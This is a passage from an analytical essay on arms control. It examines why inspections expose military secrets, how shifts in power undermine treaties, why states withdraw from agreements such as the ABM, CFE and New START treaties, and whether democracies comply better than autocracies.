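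Coe and Vaynman overstate their case when they claim that without the tradeoff Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. Safer inspections would not have made the American promise to lift sanctions more believable. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and the United States still invaded four months later. President George W. Bush had said in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go.

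Scholars also disagree about whether any inspections could have settled the matter. In *Debs Monteiro v Lake debate on Iraq War*, Debs and Monteiro describe the results of the last round of inspections as ambiguous. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group did establish that the weapons were gone. However, the group searched the country under a military occupation, after the invasion had toppled the regime. A thorough enough search can therefore prove that a state has no banned weapons, but no government would willingly accept a search on those terms.

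In principle, a neutral inspectorate could avoid the tradeoff by reporting only whether a state complied and keeping everything else secret. The UN inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be neutral, but the CIA infiltrated their teams, which shows why a state might not rely on an inspectorate's neutrality.

### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the great powers' warships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on it long before it was finished. The British Admiralty advised in 1932 that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. It accepted that small excesses in tonnage might go unnoticed but expected to detect large ones. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers did turn out to be 20 percent over their announced size, but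 no country could have hidden an extra battleship. The limits restrained naval building until the mid-1930s, when Japan gave notice that it would leave.

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Conscription gave a country a large reserve of trained men, and a factory that made passenger planes could soon make bombers. Coe and Vaynman found that British officials thought only inspections could verify such limits. The officials knew inspections could work because the Allies had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles. France insisted on inspections to be sure Germany remained weaker.

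Britain refused inspections because inspectors would have seen how few weapons and supplies it had. The head of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials similarly worried that Japan would learn how weak the defences of the Philippines were. Their fear fits the model well, because the danger in the model comes from an inspecting rival and Japan was a possible attacker. The British case fits less well because ministers were worried about an ally. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if it saw the true state of British forces.

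Another possible explanation is that governments limited battleships because they considered them offensive weapons. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in British and American records. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive, and they never agreed on which weapons counted as offensive.

Governments could have made limits on mechanised armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would then not have had to tell tanks and army lorries from ordinary vehicles. Coe and Vaynman raise this possibility in a footnote and point out that it would have meant giving up the civilian benefits of motor transport. Governments negotiating limits on any technology with civilian uses face a similar choice between a narrow limit that is hard to check and a broad one that does more economic harm.

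### The failed freeze and SALT I

In a 1951 estimate, the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. The Soviet Union raised similar concerns, but in 1959 it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had few secrets to protect. This suggests that it objected to what inspectors might learn rather than to inspection itself.

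In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences and let inspectors check. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials did not really want them either, because Soviet visitors might learn about American warheads. Eight years later, the SALT I agreement froze missile launchers without inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman credit the improvement in satellites between the two negotiations. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles. In their account, the two sides worked out what they could monitor from a distance, then chose what to limit.

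*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the same two cases differently. By 1962, American intelligence had already found the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for its missile forces and its space programme, so it was hard to tell which was which. By the early 1970s, it kept its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. According to Vaynman and Volpe, this change had little to do with better satellites. Better satellites and the clearer distinction between missiles and space rockets could both have helped, but the two papers, which share Vaynman as an author, disagree about which was decisive.

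The balance of forces had changed too. In 1964 the Soviet Union had fewer long-range weapons than the United States, and a freeze would have kept it behind. By the time of SALT I it had largely caught up. Because the two negotiations differed in so many ways, comparing them cannot show that monitoring made the agreement possible.

### How the INF negotiators made inspections safer

The two rounds of talks on the INF Treaty make a better comparison, because they concerned the same kinds of missiles and took place only a few years apart. The missiles' launchers could move at night, so satellites could not reliably count the missiles. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, saying that inspectors would use the inspections to learn the strengths and weaknesses of its weapons.

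As an agreement came closer, American officials began to worry that their own inspection proposal would let Soviet inspectors ask to enter plants that worked on radar and stealth technology. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would even have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the two sides found a compromise. One of the hardest problems was a Soviet factory that made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, and had also made the SS-20, which it banned. The two missiles looked alike from the outside and had identical first stages, but their second stages had different dimensions. Opening every canister would have revealed the design of the permitted missile, so American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could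 measure the second stage and show little else. Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreed size.

The treaty allowed several kinds of inspection but let each side permanently monitor only one factory gate. Vaynman and Volpe point out that it also ended inspections after a set period, which reduced what each side could learn over time. Hiding missiles was still possible, but both governments thought they would catch enough violations. Of the cases, this one is the best evidence for the model, because the negotiators openly discussed the tradeoff and changed the inspections to reduce it. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, wrote in his memoir that the talks could have failed over this tradeoff.

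The change on the Soviet side had more to do with politics. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about inspections of conventional forces, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders outvoted him because they had concluded that inspections would embarrass the generals without helping the United States much in a war. The secrets were much the same as before, but Mikhail Gorbachev's government judged them differently and was more willing to overrule the military. Coe and Vaynman count this as a new assessment of the tradeoff, but it supports an explanation based on domestic politics at least as well.

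### How far the cases support the theory

Earlier scholars often blamed domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic disputes over verification are bitter only because inspections are dangerous. If inspections were safe, a treaty's supporters could satisfy its opponents by agreeing to as many as they wanted. That would work with opponents who worry about cheating, but others oppose the treaty itself and demand impossible inspections to stop it. Governments do something similar with each other. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted on its own territory, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad. Such a refusal is poor evidence that the tradeoff prevented an agreement, since the offer may not have been serious.

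Coe and Vaynman say they chose these cases because the periods, weapons and types of state vary widely. They examine two pairs of Cold War negotiations in detail and others only briefly. All the cases are famous rivalries in which governments discussed inspections at length and left good records, so we can't learn from them why many other rivals never got as far as discussing inspections. A random sample of arms races might have included more cases in which neither side wanted limits.

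Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They infer that the tradeoff is responsible for a substantial part of all failures to control arms. The figure shows that these cases were important, but it does not measure how much of the spending the tradeoff caused. If the tradeoff blocked agreements that would have cut half of this spending by a quarter, it would be responsible for about 5 percent of the world's military spending. Coe and Vaynman have good evidence that officials worried about the tradeoff and that it shaped the inspections they accepted, but much less evidence that it is the main reason arms control is rare.

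### Technologies with civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe try to cover a wider range of weapons. They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves since the sixteenth century, including firearms, drones and nuclear reactors. Nearly all also have civilian uses. They classify the technologies by two variables.

Distinguishability is how easy it is to tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from civilian to military use. When the two versions are hard to tell apart, a state needs more monitoring to detect cheating.

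Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on its cost. When integration is high, inspectors checking for violations are likely to see other valuable things too, so monitoring is more dangerous for the inspected state.

Some technologies changed category over time, so the 24 technologies produce 29 cases.

| | Low integration | High integration |
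|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, such as long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements are easiest here. | 16 cases, such as warships and artillery. Agreements rely on states' own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, such as nuclear technology. Agreements need intrusive inspections, which states can often accept. | 5 cases, such as cyber weapons and drones. There are almost no agreements. |

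Nuclear technology shows why both variables matter. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so a satellite image reveals little about its purpose. But nuclear plants usually stand apart from other military activity, so an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed IAEA inspections with the United States in 1967, they worried that the Soviet Union would use them to steal industrial secrets, but they did not mention any risk to the rest of their armed forces.

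Satellites moved in the opposite direction. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. By the late 1970s, when the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Close inspections might have answered such questions, but by then satellites supported so many military and commercial activities that inspections could reveal too much. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that such disclosures could create an unacceptable risk. The two sides never agreed on a ban.

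Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves, and few outcomes would have contradicted their theory. They expect only modest prospects for agreement in 22 of the 29 cases, so either success or failure can fit. Both the failed freeze of 1964 and the successful nuclear inspections count in their favour. The Biological Weapons Convention covers a technology in the category where they expect no agreements, but they count it as support because it has no effective verification. Their firmest prediction is that states will not agree on effective inspections for a widely used technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they found no exceptions. They expect AI to fall into this category because inspectors would need access to the inner workings of AI systems. But an agreement could instead limit the data centres that train and run those systems.

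## Do shifts in power lead states to cheat or withdraw?

An agreement that both sides can monitor may still fail if one of them becomes much stronger than the other. Its terms usually reflect how strong the parties were when they signed. If the balance of power changes, the side that gained power may want better terms, and the side that lost it may want to act before its position gets worse. Political scientists who study the causes of war call this a commitment problem.

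### The commitment problem

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states fight when war is costly and some peaceful settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that states cannot guarantee how they will act in the future. A rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength if this prevented an attack today, but nobody can hold it to that promise later. Both sides know this in advance, so the declining state may start a war while it still has the advantage, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains.

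Fearon described three situations of this kind: a preventive war against a rising rival, an attack by a state that gains from striking first, and a dispute over something that affects future bargaining power. Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power, operates in all three. His examples of the third situation include Czechoslovakia's fate in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. Arms control also fits the third situation, because a state that gives up weapons has less bargaining power later.

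A simplified example shows why the speed of a shift in power matters. Suppose a declining state and its rising rival divide 1 unit in each period and value each period's unit at 90 percent of the one before, so all the units together are worth 10 today. A war would destroy a fifth of this total, and the winner would take the remaining 8 units. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 5.6 units to it. If it waits, the most its rival can offer it today is the whole of today's unit. From the next period on, it can count only on what it could get by fighting with its reduced strength.

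| Chance of winning next period | Most the declining state can expect if it waits | Value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 5.75 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 5.32 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 4.60 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 3.16 | 5.6 |

In this example, the declining state starts with a 70 percent chance of winning a war. It can accept a fall to 66 percent in one period, but not a fall to 60 percent. It could therefore lose 4 points in each of ten periods and end at 30 percent without ever having a good reason to fight, but no offer could satisfy it if it lost all 40 points at once. The numbers are invented and the exact threshold depends on them, but the same reasoning applies when the declining state's alternative is to leave an agreement or arm in secret rather than go to war.

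Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a government chooses to make, such as a nuclear weapons programme. Earlier work treated these shifts mainly as a result of economic growth, which a rival can do little about. If the rival can see a military investment perfectly, it can threaten to attack before the investment is complete. The threat deters the investment, so there is neither a shift nor a war. If the investment is hard to see, a state may hope to complete it in secret. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, even when the other state isn't arming.

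This is a strong argument for monitoring, but it assumes that the rival can credibly threaten a preventive attack, which is doubtful against a country with many nuclear weapons. Monitoring also cannot prevent shifts in power that nobody chose, such as an economic collapse, or those that happen when allies change sides.

Declining states also have options short of war. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising state is hostile. The declining state can partly contain the rising one while watching how it behaves. A hostile riser then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so real cooperation becomes more believable, and the two states can avoid war even when the shift in power is large. In arms control, this would mean keeping the agreement while preparing for its failure. The United States did this in the 1990s, when it reduced its deployed nuclear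 weapons but kept thousands of warheads in storage in case relations with Russia worsened.

### Twenty-two European agreements

These models explain why a shift in power could destroy an agreement but not how often it does. Lippert's study of 22 European conventional arms control agreements is one of the few attempts to compare successes and failures systematically. He used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for samples too large to study case by case and too small for ordinary statistics. Researchers use it to find combinations of conditions that go with an outcome, and it allows for different combinations leading to the same outcome.

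Lippert chose four conditions:

- Great power rivalry: at least two parties are great powers and rivals.
- National limits: the agreement caps a country's total stock of certain weapons or its number of troops.
- Demilitarisation: the agreement restricts forces in a particular area, such as an island or a border strip.
- Delegation: the parties hand some of the monitoring or management to an outside body.

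He then scored each agreement's success from 0 to 1, based on how long it lasted, whether the parties still carry it out, and whether they went to war with each other and why. Thirteen agreements scored 1, four scored 0, and five fell in between.

Software groups the agreements by their combination of conditions and looks for combinations that reliably lead to success or failure. It linked two combinations to failure, one of which is great power rivalry and national limits without demilitarisation or delegation. Four agreements match this combination: the London naval treaties of the 1930s, the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935, the INF Treaty and the CFE Treaty. Their failure scores, which are one minus their success scores, are 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.6. These add up to 3 out of a possible 4, a "consistency" of 0.75. The failure scores of all 22 agreements add up to 6.8, so this combination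 accounts for 44 percent of the failure in the sample, which is its "coverage".

The other failing combination covers only two agreements between Finland and Soviet Russia, in which great power rivalry played no part. Rivalry between great powers did not by itself predict failure. Averages calculated from Lippert's scores show that it mattered mainly in combination with national limits:

| Average success score | Great power rivals | No great power rivalry |
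|---|---|---|
| National limits | 0.48 (8 agreements) | 1.00 (1 agreement) |
| No national limits | 0.86 (7 agreements) | 0.73 (6 agreements) |

Only two of the eight agreements in the top left cell scored 1: the terms that the Allies imposed after the Second World War, and the 1990 settlement that allowed Germany to reunite with no more than 370,000 troops. Five of the others were limits that rivals negotiated in peacetime. Those five average 0.28, and none scored more than 0.6. A cap on the compute that the United States and China may each use for AI development would resemble these five more than it would resemble a demilitarised island.

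Lippert argues that national limits fix a balance that then changes even if every state complies. States put money into weapons the agreement doesn't cover, or alliances gain and lose members. Great powers have more resources to exploit such gaps, and they compete in so many places that a treaty on ships or tanks settles only a small part of their rivalry.

The comparison cannot confirm that shifts in power cause agreements to fail, because none of the four conditions measures such a shift. It shows that a certain type of agreement tends to fail, which is consistent with that explanation. Such agreements may also fail because they limit weapons that matter more to states than remote islands do.

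The scores are also a poor measure of compliance. In the appendix to his 2025 thesis, Lippert gives the Anglo-German agreement a 0 because the two countries were soon at war, even though he says Germany respected it during its short life. He counts the 2008 peace plan for Georgia as a success because the fighting did not resume, although Russia violated parts of the plan. He also treats Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a sign that the INF Treaty failed. A researcher who asked only whether the parties stayed within the INF limits for most of the treaty's life might well score it as a success. Raising its score from 0.6 to 1 would lower the consistency of the failing combination from 0.75 to 0.65.

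With so few cases, single coding decisions matter. The thesis appendix recodes 19 of the agreements as plain successes or failures. Seven of the nine failures were coded as having national limits, compared with two of the ten successes. But one of those seven is the Moscow treaty of 1940, which the appendix itself describes as having no national limits. Correcting this reduces the count to six of nine failures, which weakens the pattern but doesn't eliminate it.

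Most of the successful agreements after 1945 delegated to an outside body, but four interwar agreements succeeded without one, including the demilitarisation of Spitsbergen and the Åland Islands. Three later agreements scored the same on all four conditions, but those for Kosovo and Georgia held, while the Minsk agreements for eastern Ukraine failed completely despite a monitoring mission with over 1,000 staff. The monitors recorded at least 1.4 million violations between 2015 and 2019. Lippert suggests that Russia was broadly satisfied with the situation in Georgia and could accept the one in Kosovo, but regarded losing influence over Ukraine as a threat to its core interests.

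### Agreements usually freeze the existing balance

In a related study, Lippert and Jordan Becker examine how agreements affect the military balance when states sign them. In the version in Lippert's 2025 thesis, 22 of 29 European agreements kept the existing balance. In the other seven, the stronger side gave up some of its advantage but never became the weaker side. It accepted equality in three of the seven: Britain in the Washington Naval Treaty, the Soviet Union in the INF Treaty and the Warsaw Pact in the CFE Treaty.

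Money seems to have mattered. The stronger side gave something up in five of the nine cases where it was short of resources, but in only two of the 20 where it was not. One of those two was the Anglo-German agreement, in which Britain let the German navy grow from 14 to 35 percent of the size of its own.

Lippert and Becker did not examine how well the agreements worked afterwards, but Lippert's success scores allow a rough check. Agreements that kept the balance average 0.74, and those that changed it average 0.57. These data therefore give no sign that generous terms protect an agreement against later shifts in power. They do not show that concessions harm an agreement either, because only six of the agreements that changed the balance have scores, and three of those are the Washington, INF and CFE treaties, which faced the hardest rivalries.

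If most agreements freeze the balance of power at the time of signing, a state that later grows stronger has reason to resent them. Japan's departure from the naval treaties seems to be the clearest example.

### What had changed when states left?

A shift in power can be a change in capability (what each side's forces can do), in perceived threat (how likely a government thinks a rival is to use its forces), or in technology. Perceived threat can rise sharply while the forces stay the same, and technology can change the value of a limit without changing anyone's intentions. Five well-known departures from arms control agreements involved different mixtures of the three.

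| Departure | Capability | Perceived threat | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, naval treaties, 1934 | American shipbuilding about to speed up | Higher after Japan seized Manchuria | Minor |
| United States, ABM Treaty, 2001–2002 | Strongly in America's favour | Lower from Russia, higher from smaller states | Interceptors had begun to work in tests |
| Russia, CFE Treaty, 2007 and 2023 | Strongly against Russia | Higher | Precision weapons outside the treaty |
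| Russia, New START, 2023 | Close to equal in long-range nuclear forces | Much higher during the war in Ukraine | Minor |
| Baltic states, Finland and Poland, landmine ban, 2025 | Mixed | Much higher after Russia invaded Ukraine | Minor |

**Japan.** The 1922 Washington treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed Britain and the United States each. Many Japanese naval officers considered this humiliating and dangerous. In 1934 Japan demanded an equal ceiling for all three navies. Britain and the United States refused, and on 29 December Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. Japan had become more ambitious since 1922, and opponents of the treaty had pushed supporters out of senior naval posts. But the treaty also restrained the United States, whose industry could easily outbuild Japan's. For years the United States had not built up to its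 treaty limits, but in March 1934 Congress authorised a fleet of full treaty size.

Leaving the treaty therefore exposed Japan to a naval race it was likely to lose. In 1940, after France fell to Germany, the United States ordered an enormous naval expansion. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet would shrink from about 70 percent of American strength in 1941 to about 30 percent in 1944. This expected decline was one of Japan's reasons for attacking when it did, as the commitment problem predicts. The commitment problem is a weaker explanation for Japan's 1934 notice of withdrawal, which owed more to Japanese ambitions and domestic politics than to any gain in strength.

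The United States left the ABM Treaty after it had become stronger relative to Russia, which wanted to keep the treaty. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice on 13 December 2001. The treaty was originally meant to spare both superpowers a race in which each built more missiles to overcome the other's defences. By 2001 Russia was too poor to run such a race, so the United States risked less by leaving. The United States also had new interceptors to test and pointed to the missile programmes of states such as North Korea.

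Russia's immediate response to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was mild. It announced that it no longer felt bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that had never taken effect, but it also signed a new agreement to reduce deployed warheads. In 2018, however, President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and said that Russia had developed them because the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A government that judges the effects of leaving a treaty by the reaction in the first few years may underestimate the harm.

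The CFE Treaty set equal limits on the conventional weapons of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, including 20,000 tanks each. The Pact dissolved before the treaty took effect, and by 2004 every 1990 Pact member except the Soviet Union had joined NATO or become part of a member state. In *Prospects for Arms Control in Europe*, Brzoska, Finger and colleagues describe the result as a reversal of the military situation, with NATO now holding the conventional superiority it had once feared in its opponent.

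The parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe signed an adapted version in 1999 that replaced the limits on blocs with limits on individual countries. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia stopped carrying out the original treaty in December 2007 and formally left in November 2023. Technology had also changed the value of the limits, which did not cover precision-guided munitions or naval forces. NATO was strong in both. Lippert points out that the negotiators had left out the munitions because few people understood how effective they would become, and naval forces because NATO insisted.

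The shift happened because countries changed sides, which everyone could see, and the treaty's inspections worked, so hidden arming played little part. The ceilings were not much of a burden on Russia either, because its forces were mostly below them. The main exceptions were the special limits on its northern and southern flanks, which it exceeded during its wars in Chechnya.

*Under the gun*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, points to Russia's strength rather than its weakness. It argues that Russia will not take arms control seriously as long as it has a military advantage on its western flank, so Europe must rearm first. Both descriptions of the balance can be accurate, because NATO is much stronger overall but Russia can concentrate more forces near its own border. However, this makes it easy to attribute any departure to a shift in power after the fact, since researchers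 can say that a state left out of fear if it was weaker, or because it no longer needed the agreement if it was stronger. Researchers can test the theory only if they decide in advance which balance they mean and what they expect each side to do.

On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the New START treaty. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia had refused to resume them. The balance of long-range nuclear weapons between Russia and the United States had hardly changed, because the treaty had kept it level. Putin blamed American support for Ukraine, including alleged help with drone attacks on Russian nuclear bomber bases.

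Russia seems largely to have kept its promise to stay within the treaty's numerical limits, although the State Department judged that it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024. This suggests that Russia mainly objected to admitting American inspectors while the United States was arming Ukraine.

New START allowed a single extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but they reached no agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Some American officials no longer wanted a limit that did not account for China's growing arsenal.

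Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they would leave the landmine ban, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Each borders Russia or its ally Belarus. Russia never joined the ban and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine.

The balance of military capability does not explain the timing of withdrawals from the mine ban well. Finland joined the ban in 2012, when it had no allies bound to defend it, and left two years after joining NATO, while much of the Russian army was fighting in Ukraine. By then the Finnish government had changed its estimate of what Russia might do, and the war in Ukraine had shown that minefields could still slow an attacking army. Governments also worried about Russia's plans to enlarge its forces after the war.

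In four of the five cases, the departing state saw a growing threat from a party or neighbour that mattered to the agreement. In the fifth, the United States worried about states outside the ABM Treaty. Only two of the exits followed large shifts in capability, one in favour of the departing state and one against it. The evidence for the role of threat is weakened, though, by the terms of most security treaties, which allow a state to leave only if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A government that wants to leave for other reasons therefore has to cite a threat.

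A rising threat doesn't always lead states to withdraw, either. *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind* (Bonin, 2016) notes that American-Soviet talks began during the Vietnam War and continued while the two sides competed around the world. The United States refused to ratify SALT II after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, yet it stayed within most of that agreement's limits until late 1986.

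### Does an exit clause prevent cheating?

All of the agreements above told their members how to leave. The notice periods differ considerably:

| Agreement | Notice required |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years |
| ABM Treaty, INF Treaty | Six months |
| Landmine ban | Six months, or until the end of any war in which the state is then fighting |
| CFE Treaty | 150 days |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, New START | Three months |

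Barbara Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001) offers one explanation for why governments include clauses that let states leave an agreement. In her model, the more uncertain states are at signing about who will gain, the more they prefer a limited duration and a chance to renegotiate. Her main case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany and Italy did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever without knowing how the treaty would affect them, so the negotiators set a first term of 25 years. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

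Laurence Helfer, in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, so leaving is a regular part of international law. He compares an exit clause to insurance. A government that knows it can leave if things go badly will accept deeper commitments, and more governments will join. A threat to leave can also persuade other members to change terms that no longer suit everyone.

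A state that simply wants to be free of a limit should therefore have less reason to cheat if it can leave lawfully. Finland, for example, had no use for secret mines, since a minefield deters an invasion better if the invader knows about it. Withdrawing openly took six months and drew some criticism.

The argument fails when the forbidden weapon is valuable because others don't have it. A state that leaves openly frees its rivals to arm too, so it has reason to cheat in secret while they remain bound. The Biological Weapons Convention lets members leave on three months' notice, but the Soviet Union stayed in and cheated in secret. Russia could have left the INF Treaty on six months' notice, but according to the United States it secretly developed a forbidden missile instead. An exit clause may also lead a state to cheat first and leave later, once it nearly has the weapon. When North Korea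 announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it had been suspected for a decade of hiding plutonium.

No study seems to have tested whether states cheat less on arms control agreements that are easier to leave. A test would be difficult because nearly all modern agreements have a withdrawal clause, and their notice periods reflect the weapons involved. Two years' notice suited battleships, which took longer than that to build, but three months' notice gives little protection if a state can finish a weapon in that time or already has.

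Stricter exit clauses can also lead states to leave irregularly. Under the landmine ban, a state that is at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine, which had been at war with Russia for years, therefore had no quick lawful way out. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension, and it kept using mines during the war.

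### Agreements that survived large shifts

The Soviet Union signed START with the United States in July 1991 and collapsed that December, leaving its long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Over the next decade, Russia's economy shrank dramatically and its armed forces decayed. This was probably the largest and fastest shift in power between two nuclear rivals. Yet START took effect in 1994, both sides completed their reductions on time in 2001, and the treaty ran for its full 15 years.

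Several things helped START survive the Soviet collapse. In May 1992 the four states that inherited Soviet nuclear weapons agreed to take over the Soviet Union's obligations under the treaty, and all but Russia promised to give up the weapons. The United States paid for much of the dismantling. Russia kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the United States even as its conventional forces and economy weakened, so its decline never threatened its ability to deter an attack.

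START also suited both sides after the shift in power. Russia could not afford its old arsenal and would probably have reduced it anyway, so the treaty mainly restrained the stronger United States. The United States could have outbuilt Russia but had little reason to, and it valued inspections that showed where the former Soviet weapons were. START survived partly because neither side had to give up much to stay within its limits any longer, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect. The 1990 cap on German troops has been easy to keep for a similar reason. Germany became the richest country in Europe, but by the 2010s its armed forces were about half the permitted size.

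Agreements about places have lasted even longer. Sweden and Finland, among others, agreed in 1921 to keep the Åland Islands in the Baltic Sea demilitarised. The islands still have that status after the collapse of the Soviet Union and Finland's entry into NATO. The Montreux Convention of 1936, which governs the passage of warships through the Turkish Straits, is still in force after a world war and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Both agreements have assured the neighbouring powers that a rival would not control an important place, which each power wanted whatever its relative strength.

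Ukraine's part in the START settlement had a worse outcome. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads, though Moscow controlled the systems needed to launch them. In December 1994 it agreed to give them up, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised in return to respect its borders. The last warheads left in 1996. By 2014 Russia had recovered much of its strength and broke the promise by seizing Crimea. Experts still dispute whether Ukraine could ever have used the weapons, but it gave up bargaining power in return for a commitment that Russia had no reason to keep once it was stronger.

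## Do democracies keep arms agreements better than autocracies?

Russia had become an autocracy by the time it broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders, and many Western officials think autocracies generally break their commitments. Democracies have also abandoned arms control agreements, but they have usually done so openly. Most researchers have studied which states seek weapons or support treaties, and few have directly compared how well democracies and autocracies comply.

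### Why secret cheating should be harder in a democracy

A large secret weapons programme needs money, buildings and hundreds or thousands of employees. In a democracy, the legislature approves the budget and can question officials, and courts can rule a programme illegal. An employee who objects can go to a newspaper with less fear than in a dictatorship.

In a big programme, small differences in that fear greatly affect whether the secret comes out. Suppose 500 people work on a programme for ten years, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99 percent. If each person's yearly chance is one in 10,000, it falls to 39 percent.

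Congress has sometimes helped hold the executive branch to American arms control commitments. In 1970 President Richard Nixon ordered the destruction of the country's toxin weapons, but the CIA secretly kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison. A Senate committee revealed this in 1975. Congress also made the Reagan administration keep its missile defence tests within the traditional interpretation of the ABM Treaty.

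The record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also supports the argument. None of the eight members listed earlier as seeking nuclear weapons was an established democracy at the time. But many democratic members had American protection and so had less need for the bomb, and two democracies that did want it, India and Israel, never joined. Alliances and decisions about joining may therefore explain the record as much as democratic institutions do.

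### The claim that hostile autocracies cheat

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute sceptical of arms control, makes a much stronger claim. In the foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), the institute's co-founder Keith Payne says that authoritarian governments opposed to the West "typically violate" limits that get in their way. Dodge adds that the United States follows treaties to the letter and even avoids programmes that would violate only their "spirit". In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, another paper from the institute, Trachtenberg (2025) says that the Soviet Union exploited this American habit by cheating.

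The Soviet biological weapons programme and Syria's hidden chemical weapons are clear examples. However, a selection of notorious cases cannot show what "typically" happens. A fair count would include inconvenient limits that hostile autocracies kept, such as the INF Treaty's requirement that the Soviet Union destroy 1,846 missiles. It would also compare the autocracies' record with how democracies treat inconvenient limits. The United States left the ABM Treaty when it wanted missile defences, and Finland left the landmine ban when it wanted mines.

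The best-known lists of violators also come mainly from one side. The State Department judges American compliance along with that of other countries in its yearly report, and regularly finds the United States in compliance. Russia has made accusations of its own, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles banned by the INF Treaty. The United States replied that the site lacked the necessary equipment. In August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a cruise missile from a land-based launcher of the same family. The test did not prove a violation, but it made the Russian complaint harder to dismiss.

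Trachtenberg also blames Russian violations for the United States' 2020 withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Russia had restricted some flights. But many Democrats in Congress thought these problems did not justify leaving, and the United States did not allege a material breach in its formal notice of withdrawal.

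Some democracies have cheated in secret. From the mid-1920s, Germany's army trained pilots and later tank crews in the Soviet Union, although the Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks or an air force. The Manchester Guardian exposed part of this cooperation in December 1926. Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, denounced it in parliament, and the government lost a confidence vote the next day. But the training continued until 1933. In 1931 a court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to 18 months in prison for publishing an article about secret military aviation. Germany had a free press and an elected parliament, but neither had much control over the army, and the courts sided with the army.

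South Korea is a smaller case. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, when the country was already a democracy. It said the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge.

### Personalist dictators and nuclear weapons

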